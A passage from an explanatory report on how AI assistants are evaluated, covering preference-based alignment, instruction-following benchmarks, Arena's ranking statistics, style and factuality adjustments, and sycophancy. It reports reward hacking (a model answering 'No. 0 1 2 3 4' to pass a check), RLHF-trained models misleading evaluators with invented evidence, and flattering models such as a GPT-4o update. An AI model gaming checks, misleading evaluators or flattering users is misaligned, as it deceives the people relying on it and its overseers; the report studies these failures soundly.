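A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong target altogether. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise what they call the preferentist approach, a cluster of four views:

- People's behaviour is roughly the maximising of their preferences, which a single numerical scale can represent.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
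- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- It is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

OpenAI's reward model shows what the single scale amounts to in practice. It gives answers A and B scores r_A and r_B, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rule

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

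People should choose A about 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and about 95% of the time if it is three points higher. The rule treats mistakes as random variation around one true ordering. Tan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic. For instance, the framing of a choice can push most people in the same direction, and collecting more votes then makes the wrong answer look more certain.

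They also argue that people can't always rank their options, because the values involved have no common measure. For example, a tenant might be choosing between a warm letter that concedes a little and a firm one that concedes nothing. If the tenant found the two equally good, fixing a comma in one would be enough to make it the better choice. If the fix makes no difference, the tenant is unable to compare the letters rather than indifferent between them, and any pair of scores would misrepresent that.

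Preferences also change. On this view, people construct them from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what someone cares about. Tan and colleagues would align a general assistant with an ideal of a good assistant that the people affected would have to agree on. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants. It informs people about hard choices but leaves the decisions to them, puts their values ahead of a passing request, and respects others.

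Tan and colleagues concede part of the case for preference data. They accept that in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, such as grocery shopping or mathematics homework, people do trade their values off against one another, and a single score can be adequate. Much everyday use is similar, since someone who wants a paragraph tightened rarely has to choose between incomparable values.

A defender can also say that somebody still has to decide whether an answer lives up to the ideal. Tan and colleagues agree, and add that RLHF already works this way despite its name. OpenAI's contractors judged how well an answer met standards such as truthfulness, rather than reporting what they wanted for themselves. Tan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Under their objection, people would still judge answers, but evaluators should ask them "Which of these would a good assistant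 have written?" rather than "Which do you prefer?", at least if the judges know what a good assistant does.

Another reply is that values are too vague to measure, whereas anyone can count votes. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) tries to make values measurable by defining them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only means to something else. Researchers can ask people about these criteria. The hardest objection to answer is about who sets the standard, since an ideal of good assistance written by others may override what users know about their own lives. Tan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standard. They don't show that this would succeed, and different groups disagree even about single answers.

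### Testing instruction following directly

Some researchers avoid these disputes by testing only the part of a request that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval to avoid relying on human judges or judge models. It has around 500 prompts, each with one or more of 25 types of checkable instruction, such as "write more than 400 words" or "mention the keyword AI at least three times". Evaluators report the share of individual instructions that a model follows and, as a stricter measure, the share of prompts for which it follows every instruction.

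Such constraints occur in real requests. OpenAI's contractors found explicit ones, not counting safety constraints, in about a quarter of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. But models can easily be trained on a fixed list of 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints, handling familiar ones well but new ones badly. Their own test, IFBench, has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Pyatkin and colleagues concede that its constraints can seem contrived, and that many constraints real users set are hard to check. For example, a simple program can't verify that a model has followed the instruction "make it sound less stiff".

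*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models on conversations in which the right answer depends on earlier turns. If the tenant mentioned at the start that the landlord lives downstairs, a letter written five messages later should take that into account without a reminder. Tests of longer conversations need a judge, so a model marks each answer against criteria specific to that conversation, and its verdicts agree fairly well with those of experienced human raters. In January 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%, although the leading models had near-perfect scores on older tests of conversation. Those models are now long out of date, so the score is better evidence of a serious weakness that the older tests missed than of how current assistants perform.

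*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tests complex instructions and conversations of several turns, using human-written rubrics. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on part of AdvancedIF in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. In its reasoning mode, Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B met 77.8% of the individual criteria but passed only 41.1% of the tasks. People notice this difference in ordinary use, because a letter with the wrong date needs rewriting even if everything else is right.

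### Full marks for not answering

Yoon and colleagues also tested leading models on IFBench and found that some passed its checks while hardly answering the question. Given one request without added constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a good explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers also required the answer to include exactly five numbers, the model replied, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and IFBench's program counted five numbers and gave it full credit, while the judges rated it 2.00.

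Among the models compared, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an odd constraint can spoil even a careful writer's answer and the judges rewarded depth, which put short replies at a disadvantage. But a model can include five numbers in an answer and still explain something.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the check leaves out. For a request x, an added constraint c and an answer y,

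p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

On the right, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which is what IFBench's program checks. The other factor, p(y | x), is how likely the answer would be for the same request without the constraint. A row of digits fully meets the constraint but is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation.

The omission matters more when developers train models on the same checks. Yoon and colleagues trained models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and rewarded them only for satisfying constraints. The average constraint score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of the answers' quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. Someone who saw only the constraint scores would think the models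 had become much better at following instructions. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used service for comparing models, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

When the team added the missing factor by rewarding answers simply for being likely given the request, a small model learned to repeat itself, because repetition is highly predictable. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) to 1,677, and they got worse. The team had success with a bonus for answers whose likelihood fell between two limits, which it set using answers the model gave before this training, with and without the constraint. Constraint scores then rose to 34.6% on average, and quality stayed at 4.6.

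Tests with broader criteria showed some of the damage from training on constraints alone. The smallest model's pass rate on AdvancedIF fell from 18.1% to 12.4%, but Qwen3-4B's, in reasoning mode, rose from 41.1% to 44.6%. Preference labels aren't a reliable substitute either. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes trying to use LLMBar, a dataset that marks the better of two answers to each instruction, to check whether answers follow their instructions. The researchers abandoned it as unreliable because the preferred answer hadn't necessarily followed the instruction.

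## How do people's votes become a ranking?

A voter reads the whole answer, so a reply made of stray digits is unlikely to do as well as it did on IFBench. But each preference vote compares only two answers to one prompt. To rank many models, Arena must combine votes from people who saw different prompts and different pairs of models, and the method it uses affects which model ranks first.

### From a prompt to a vote

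A visitor types any request they like. Arena sends it to two models and shows the answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor clicks one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, "tie" or "both are bad". People who can't decide may keep talking to both models before voting, but most don't. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.3 turns per conversation. Arena collects comparisons instead of scores because it's hard to get a crowd of strangers to grade by the same standard.

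Visitors see the models' names only after they vote, and then they get new models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

Arena doesn't count every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters. One removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for instance by asking its name, and this excludes less than 4% of votes. Another limits how many votes count for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

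The site has grown a lot, though it's hard to say by how much. In January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Arena (2026) now claims more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. But *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of side-by-side evaluations at "more than 10 million" in June. Arena's total may include votes on images, video and code, but neither source explains the difference.

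### Fitting strengths to the votes

The Bradley–Terry model follows the same rule as OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT, but its strengths, s, belong to whole language models instead of single answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Arena finds the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that launched the site, describes the set-up. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome y is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that minimise the average of

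−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the predicted chance of a win for the left model. If p is 0.9, a win adds 0.11 to the total and a loss adds 2.30, so confident mistakes are the most costly.

Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Multiplying the strengths by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the scale of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In general,

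lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning).

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and beats C in 75 of 100, while B and C have never been compared. A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1 against B and 3 to 1 against C, so A leads B by about 70 points and C by about 191. B then leads C by about 120 points, or odds of 2 to 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts that B will beat C in about 67% of votes.

Now suppose B and C do meet in 100 votes and split them evenly. No set of strengths can match all three results. The best fit is a compromise that puts A 109 points above B and 145 above C:

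| Pair | Observed wins for the first model | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 65% |
| A and C | 75% | 70% |
| B and C | 50% | 55% |

All three predictions are off by about five points. With so few votes, this could be chance, since a mismatch this large would occur about 6% of the time even if Bradley–Terry were correct. If the same percentages came from 1,000 votes per pair, chance would be a very poor explanation.

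A lasting mismatch can arise when models are good at different things. Suppose half the prompts ask for letters and half ask for code. On letters, B wins 80% of its votes against either rival, and A and C split their votes evenly. On code, A always wins, and C beats B 80% of the time. Averaging across both kinds of prompt gives the results in the table's middle column. Someone who wants a letter written should choose B, but the overall ranking puts B more than 100 points behind A.

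Regression makes it easy to add terms for other influences on a vote, which is how style control works. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. These votes have counted towards the ranking since May. Arena found two new biases in them, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. It added a term for each, so that these effects no longer count as part of a model's strength.

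### The difference from chess

Arena used to report Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo updates a player's rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result comes from the same formula as Bradley–Terry, and K sets the size of the adjustment. If K is 32, beating an equal opponent adds 16 points. A game's effect on the rating shrinks as more games are played. With K at 32 and equal opponents whose ratings stay steady, it falls to about a tenth after 50 more games.

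This makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A released version of a language model usually stays the same, so old votes are as informative as new ones. A single fit to all the votes gives them equal weight, regardless of order. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that scores updated vote by vote never converge to the true strengths, while scores from a single fit do, if true strengths exist. The example with letters and code shows why that condition matters.

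### From a score to a rank

Arena lists a public model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. Even in the best case, against evenly matched opponents whose strengths are already known, 1,000 votes leave a 95% confidence interval of about 22 points on either side of the score. Halving that interval takes four times as many votes. A model with a five-point lead wins 50.7% of direct comparisons, and distinguishing that lead from no lead would take about 18,500 votes between the two models.

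Until July 2025, Arena estimated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the scores each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing.

Since November 2025 Arena has published two kinds of rank. The raw rank simply orders models by score. The rank spread gives the best and worst places a model could have, given everyone's intervals:

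- Its best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own.
- Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

Suppose three models' scores have intervals of 1495 to 1505, 1490 to 1502, and 1475 to 1485. The first two intervals overlap, so either of those models could be first, and the last model is third. Headlines about a new leader are usually based on the raw rank, which can change while the intervals still overlap.

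These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes. Chiang and colleagues recommend a type of interval that remains valid even when Bradley–Terry is wrong, but it then gives a range for the best-fitting strength. In the letters-and-code example, Arena could measure that strength almost perfectly with ten million votes, and the prediction for B against C would still be wrong.

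### Which models meet

Arena can save votes by choosing the pairs carefully. The rule that Chiang and colleagues set out in 2024 gives each pair a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair has so far and v is the estimated variance of its results. Each square root measures the uncertainty about the pair, before and after one more vote, so the rule favours the pairs about which another vote would reveal most. Between two pairs with the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400. This is active sampling.

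Arena has since moved to a simpler policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments. An earlier version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), gave an example of such an adjustment, showing new and leading models more often. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models.

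Uneven sampling would distort the ranking if every vote counted the same, because a model's score would depend too much on the opponents it happened to meet most. Arena therefore gives less weight to votes on pairs that come up often. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each of its votes gets a quarter of the weight. Arena claims that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it chooses, but that can't be true for pairs that never meet. The weighting also means that a handful of votes on a rare pair can count for a lot. Arena acknowledges in its log that the weights widen the confidence intervals and produce more ties in the ranking.

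### What a tied vote is worth

Chiang and colleagues write their formulas mainly for clear wins but allow the outcome of a vote to be any number from 0 to 1. A tie can then count as half a win for each model, as in chess.

Suppose A beats B in 40 votes, loses 20 and ties 40. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 60 out of 100 and leads by about 70 points, as in the first example. Without the ties, A wins 40 of 60 votes and leads by about 120 points. Both figures are valid, but the smaller one reflects all requests, while the larger one reflects only those where people had a preference.

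The choice matters because votes from direct chats include no ties. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena leaves skipped votes out. If the people who skip are mostly those who would have clicked "tie", votes from direct chats will make models look further apart than other votes do.

A vote of "both are bad" is harder to fit into a ranking. It is the only option that records absolute quality, but if it counts as half a win for each model, a vote that two letters are useless affects the score in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones.

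### Average win rates by another name

With evenly sampled pairs, Bradley–Terry ranks models in exactly the order of their average win rates. This follows from the way the regression works. At the best fit, the derivative of the total loss with respect to each model's strength is zero. For model m this gives

Σ n_mk (w_mk − p_mk) = 0,

where the sum runs over all opponents k, n_mk is the number of votes between m and k, w_mk is the share that m won, and p_mk is the share that the fit predicts. Each model's predicted wins must therefore add up to its actual wins, even if every single pair is wrong. In the table above, A won 60 and 75 votes, and the fit predicts about 65 and 70. Both pairs of numbers add up to 135.

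If all pairs have the same number of votes, n_mk cancels out:

Σ w_mk = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(s_m − s_k)).

The left side is m's average win rate multiplied by the number of opponents. Adding ½ to both sides, which is the chance that m would beat an identical copy of itself, makes the sum on the right cover every model, including m. The right side is then the same increasing function of strength for every model, so the model with the higher average win rate must also have the higher strength.

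When all models have met equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks them in the same order as their average win rates, which are also called Borda scores after an eighteenth-century method of counting votes in elections. This is approximately true of Arena's basic fit too, because its weights imitate even sampling, although style control and other added terms can change the order. Bradley–Terry is still useful for predicting votes between models that have seldom met.

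A known weakness of the Borda score is that a model's place depends on which others are present. In the example, B and C split their direct votes evenly, and B ranks higher only because it does better against A. Without A, they would be tied. If a new model D loses to B in 60% of votes and to C in 80%, B's average win rate becomes (40 + 50 + 60) / 3 = 50%, and C's becomes (25 + 50 + 80) / 3 = 51.7%. C then moves ahead of B, even though neither model has changed and there are no new votes between them.

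If Bradley–Terry described the votes exactly, this could happen only through random error. How often it happens on Arena depends on how far real votes depart from Bradley–Terry. Arena keeps votes involving retired models in its calculation, so those models can still affect the order of the ones displayed. A company that enters many similar models also changes the set of opponents for everyone else, which raises the question of manipulation.

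Win rates can depend on the random numbers that models use to pick each word. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual practice, in which each model draws its own random numbers, with a version in which all models share them. With shared numbers, two copies of the same model would give identical answers and always tie, instead of each winning about half of the decisive votes. Sharing doesn't change how often a model gives any particular answer, only which answers are compared with each other. On fixed tests, it leads to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. But the paper proves that with votes on more than two models, sharing can change the ranking itself, even with unlimited data. In experiments on prompts from Arena, the two methods produced different win rates, but a language model cast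 the votes.

### Other ways to rank

Arena has published the code behind its leaderboards and releases some of its votes, so researchers can inspect its method and try others on the same data. Its AutoEval service also offers a ranking that uses reward models based on Arena's votes.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method from 2025, replaces each model's single strength with one that depends on the prompt. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, give the general form:

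P(j beats k on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j(x) − s_k(x) + b(x))).

Here b(x) accounts for any advantage of being shown in a particular position. Since nobody has thousands of votes on the same prompt, a neural network or similar program has to estimate the strengths from votes on other prompts. In the letters-and-code example, such a ranking could put B first for letters and A first for code. That is more useful than an overall rank to someone with a particular task, or to a service that sends each request to the most suitable model. But the method still uses Bradley–Terry for each prompt, and Frauen and colleagues point out that neural networks make valid confidence intervals hard to obtain.

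Their own approach is nonparametric, meaning that it doesn't assume a fixed formula linking strengths to votes. It works in three steps:

1. The evaluator decides what the ranking should measure. This could be the Borda score, the closest Bradley–Terry fit, or a score based on imaginary voters who keep switching between models according to people's preferences. A model scores higher in this last case if the voters spend more time on it.
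2. A program estimates how likely people are to prefer each model to each other one on a given prompt. It can be any machine-learning program, or a judge model.
3. The evaluator computes the scores from these estimates and uses the human votes to correct for errors in them.

The correction makes valid confidence intervals possible even if the judge model is biased. Frauen and colleagues also work out which comparisons to collect on a limited budget. Their method's main assumptions are that every pair has some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, and that which pairs get compared doesn't depend on how the vote would have gone. The method also leaves the choice in the first step to the evaluator. Frauen and colleagues accept that no ranking method is best in every respect, so two careful evaluators could publish different leaderboards from the same votes.

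Any method that gives each model one score works poorly when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every voter is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of votes. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same strength, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

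*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) turns the ranking into a game instead. Two players each choose a model, or a set of probabilities for picking one at random, and each tries to have the model that voters prefer. The solution is a choice that no other choice beats on average, which social-choice theorists call a maximal lottery. The models in it are the winners. For the circle, it gives each model a probability of one third. If one model beats every other in direct votes, the solution is that model alone, and adding more models doesn't change this as long as the winner beats them too. In the earlier example, A would therefore remain the winner after D joined if A also beat D.

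Ma and colleagues extend the idea to find a separate set of winners for each kind of prompt or group of users. In experiments on simulated and real data, their method consistently identified the best models. It doesn't produce a full ranking, so it wouldn't help a buyer who can't afford any of the winners choose among the remaining models.

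## What do votes reward besides quality?

Bradley–Terry and its alternatives take the votes as given. But voters also respond to an answer's length, its confidence and how much it agrees with them. The same voter may also judge more harshly this year than last. Researchers have measured each of these effects, and platforms have tried to correct for several, with mixed success.

### Length and formatting

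In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although users' experience suggested that Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) looked for the reason in the way the answers were written. It introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression. One is for length in tokens, and the others are for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, which models produce with a simple markup language called Markdown. The chance that A beats B becomes

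P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z is a difference between the two answers in one feature, calculated as

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and then rescaled so that the four features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before rescaling, a 520-token answer against a 500-token one gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens both times. The regression estimates the coefficients γ together with the strengths s, so each strength now describes how a model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting.

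| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other features. If the rescaling uses standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other gains about 43 points on Arena's scale, enough to win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Lists seem important only when length is left out of the analysis, probably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

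When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth and the older Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, while a version of GPT-4o stayed first. LMSYS also announced a substantial rise for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but in its own table that model stays sixth overall and gains one place on hard prompts.

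LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. The regression compares answers that happened to differ in length, and some answers are longer because they are better, for instance because they work through a problem step by step. In those cases, style control removes credit that the model earned. The adjusted ranking may also be less suitable for choosing a model, since good formatting makes an answer easier to use and the person who picks the top model gets its answers with their usual length and layout.

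Other platforms, such as Scale AI's voting service, show similar effects. The service interrupts people's chats to offer them a comparison. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties accounting for some of the remainder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, dropped from first place to fourth under style control. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thinking, but acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the pattern.

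The size of these effects depends on the product. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style influenced votes differently when models could search the web, so it turned style control off by default on its search leaderboard. Liu (2026), on a personal blog, tried to predict the winners of 140,000 Arena comparisons from style features alone. Given one comparison that the left answer won and one that it lost, Liu's method identified which was which about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Style therefore leaves most of each vote unexplained, but its effect is strong enough to move a model several places, and a developer could tune a model to exploit it. Judge models also tend to rate longer answers higher.

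### Confident mistakes

A program can count an answer's words, but finding its false claims takes work that many voters don't do. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers assess 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked which of ten errors it contained. They then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the request.

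The crowd workers who marked errors were unreliable too. As an attention check, the team sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different request. The workers correctly rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no less true. They had apparently let their overall impression affect their judgement of the details.

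In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, then checked a subset of the answers themselves. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer.

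Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises ratings, since people may also perceive good answers as more confident. The cautious answers received the lowest ratings, but the models were instructed to write as if they didn't know the topic, which probably made those answers less useful. The evidence about missed errors is stronger, although it relies on the researchers' own checks, which they admit are not strictly unbiased.

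Missed errors do more harm when developers train a model on the verdicts, because the model can then learn to make errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks:

- **Questions about a long passage.** The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
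- **Programming problems.** Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it.

Both tasks have known answers, so the team could check whether the answers people approved were correct. It evaluated each model before and after RLHF. For the questions, it tried two reward models, one of them trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

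| Task | Reward in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions | Model of verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people approved more of the answers, but barely more of the answers were correct. With the reward model trained on Arena votes, evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. In the table's second row, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

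The student evaluators' comments show some of what changed with training. The trained models backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and still failed on difficult inputs, but they passed the evaluators' tests. This isn't surprising, because evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, and the team had based the training reward on similar tests.

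The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. More time would probably have reduced the effect. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and developers now check much of a model's code and mathematics automatically. But no such check exists for advice or a letter, and an unpaid voter on a website may well spend less than three minutes.

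Another study suggests the problem extends beyond hurried crowd workers. In *Style Over Substance*, first released in 2023, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and judge models answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Arena's factuality adjustment

Style control tries to remove the influence of presentation on votes. On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a different remedy, a ranking that combines votes with a separate check of the facts. Arena describes how it works:

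1. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and splits each answer into individual claims.
2. It keeps those that are unambiguous and that someone could check on the web. The age of the US president qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job doesn't.
3. AI agents with access to web search estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims that it has already verified.
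4. The answer with the higher average probability wins the fact check, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win.

If t_A and t_B are the two averages, the result for A is

1 / (1 + e^−(t_A − t_B)/T),

where T is a constant that Arena chose so that these results vary as much as human votes do. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. If neither answer contains a checkable claim, Arena uses only the vote.

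A composite Bradley–Terry model then fits one set of strengths to both kinds of result. Leaving out a small technical penalty, it minimises

(1 − w) × loss on the votes + w × loss on the fact checks.

The weight w is 25%. At 0% the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100% only on factual accuracy. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the 25% weight is meant to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting people's preferences. The number isn't derived from a calculation, and a different weight would give a different order. Visitors have to switch the adjustment on and can't change the weight.

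All the published figures come from Arena itself:

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Comparisons with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

At 87% accuracy per claim, an answer with five claims would be entirely correct only about half the time if errors were independent (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the share of fully correct answers higher. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions, such as a tenant's question about a lease.

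Vote scores and factuality scores are only weakly correlated across models, so a model's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as w rises. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or hold steady. By Arena's measure, OpenAI is the only company whose flagship models have steadily become both more popular and more accurate.

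The fact check also has weaknesses. A model can do well by claiming very little, because one safe claim scores higher than ten claims of which nine are true. The votes are supposed to counter this, since people don't like empty answers. Arena also calls its checking "very pedantic", so it may penalise slips that no reader would mind. And the check doesn't cover claims about the conversation, such as a model's false claim that it ran tests.

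### Flattery

A fact check would miss an answer that merely praises a bad plan, because a web search can't refute "What a brave decision!" Arena has studied a related influence on votes, the tone of an answer. In an extension of style control, it counted emojis and had one of Google's models sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except plain negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to make fun of them.

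Adjusting the rankings for tone, emojis and formatting lowered xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7. But a cheerful answer isn't necessarily sycophantic. If a runner thinks their knee is nothing to worry about, a model can warmly tell them to see a doctor. It can also be sycophantic in a sober tone, by agreeing with them.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a dataset of human preferences that developers use for training, a match with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models mostly chose correct answers over sycophantic ones, but they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

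OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

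The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this its best assessment and didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

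Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It relied on the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the test results and user feedback are good.

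*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

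On Arena, the person who votes is usually the person who asked, and so the one being flattered.

### Rising standards

Whether a voter clicks "both are bad" depends on how good an answer must be for that voter to accept it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) call this threshold r in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The voter rejects both answers when q_A and q_B, the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, are both below r.

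To find out if voters had become harder to satisfy, the researchers needed models that hadn't changed. They used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of such models. Some were dated versions that companies promise to leave alone, and others had published parameters. The researchers excluded names like "gemini-pro", which can refer to a succession of models. They then fitted, in essence,

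chance of "both are bad" = a constant for each pair + β × months since May 2023.

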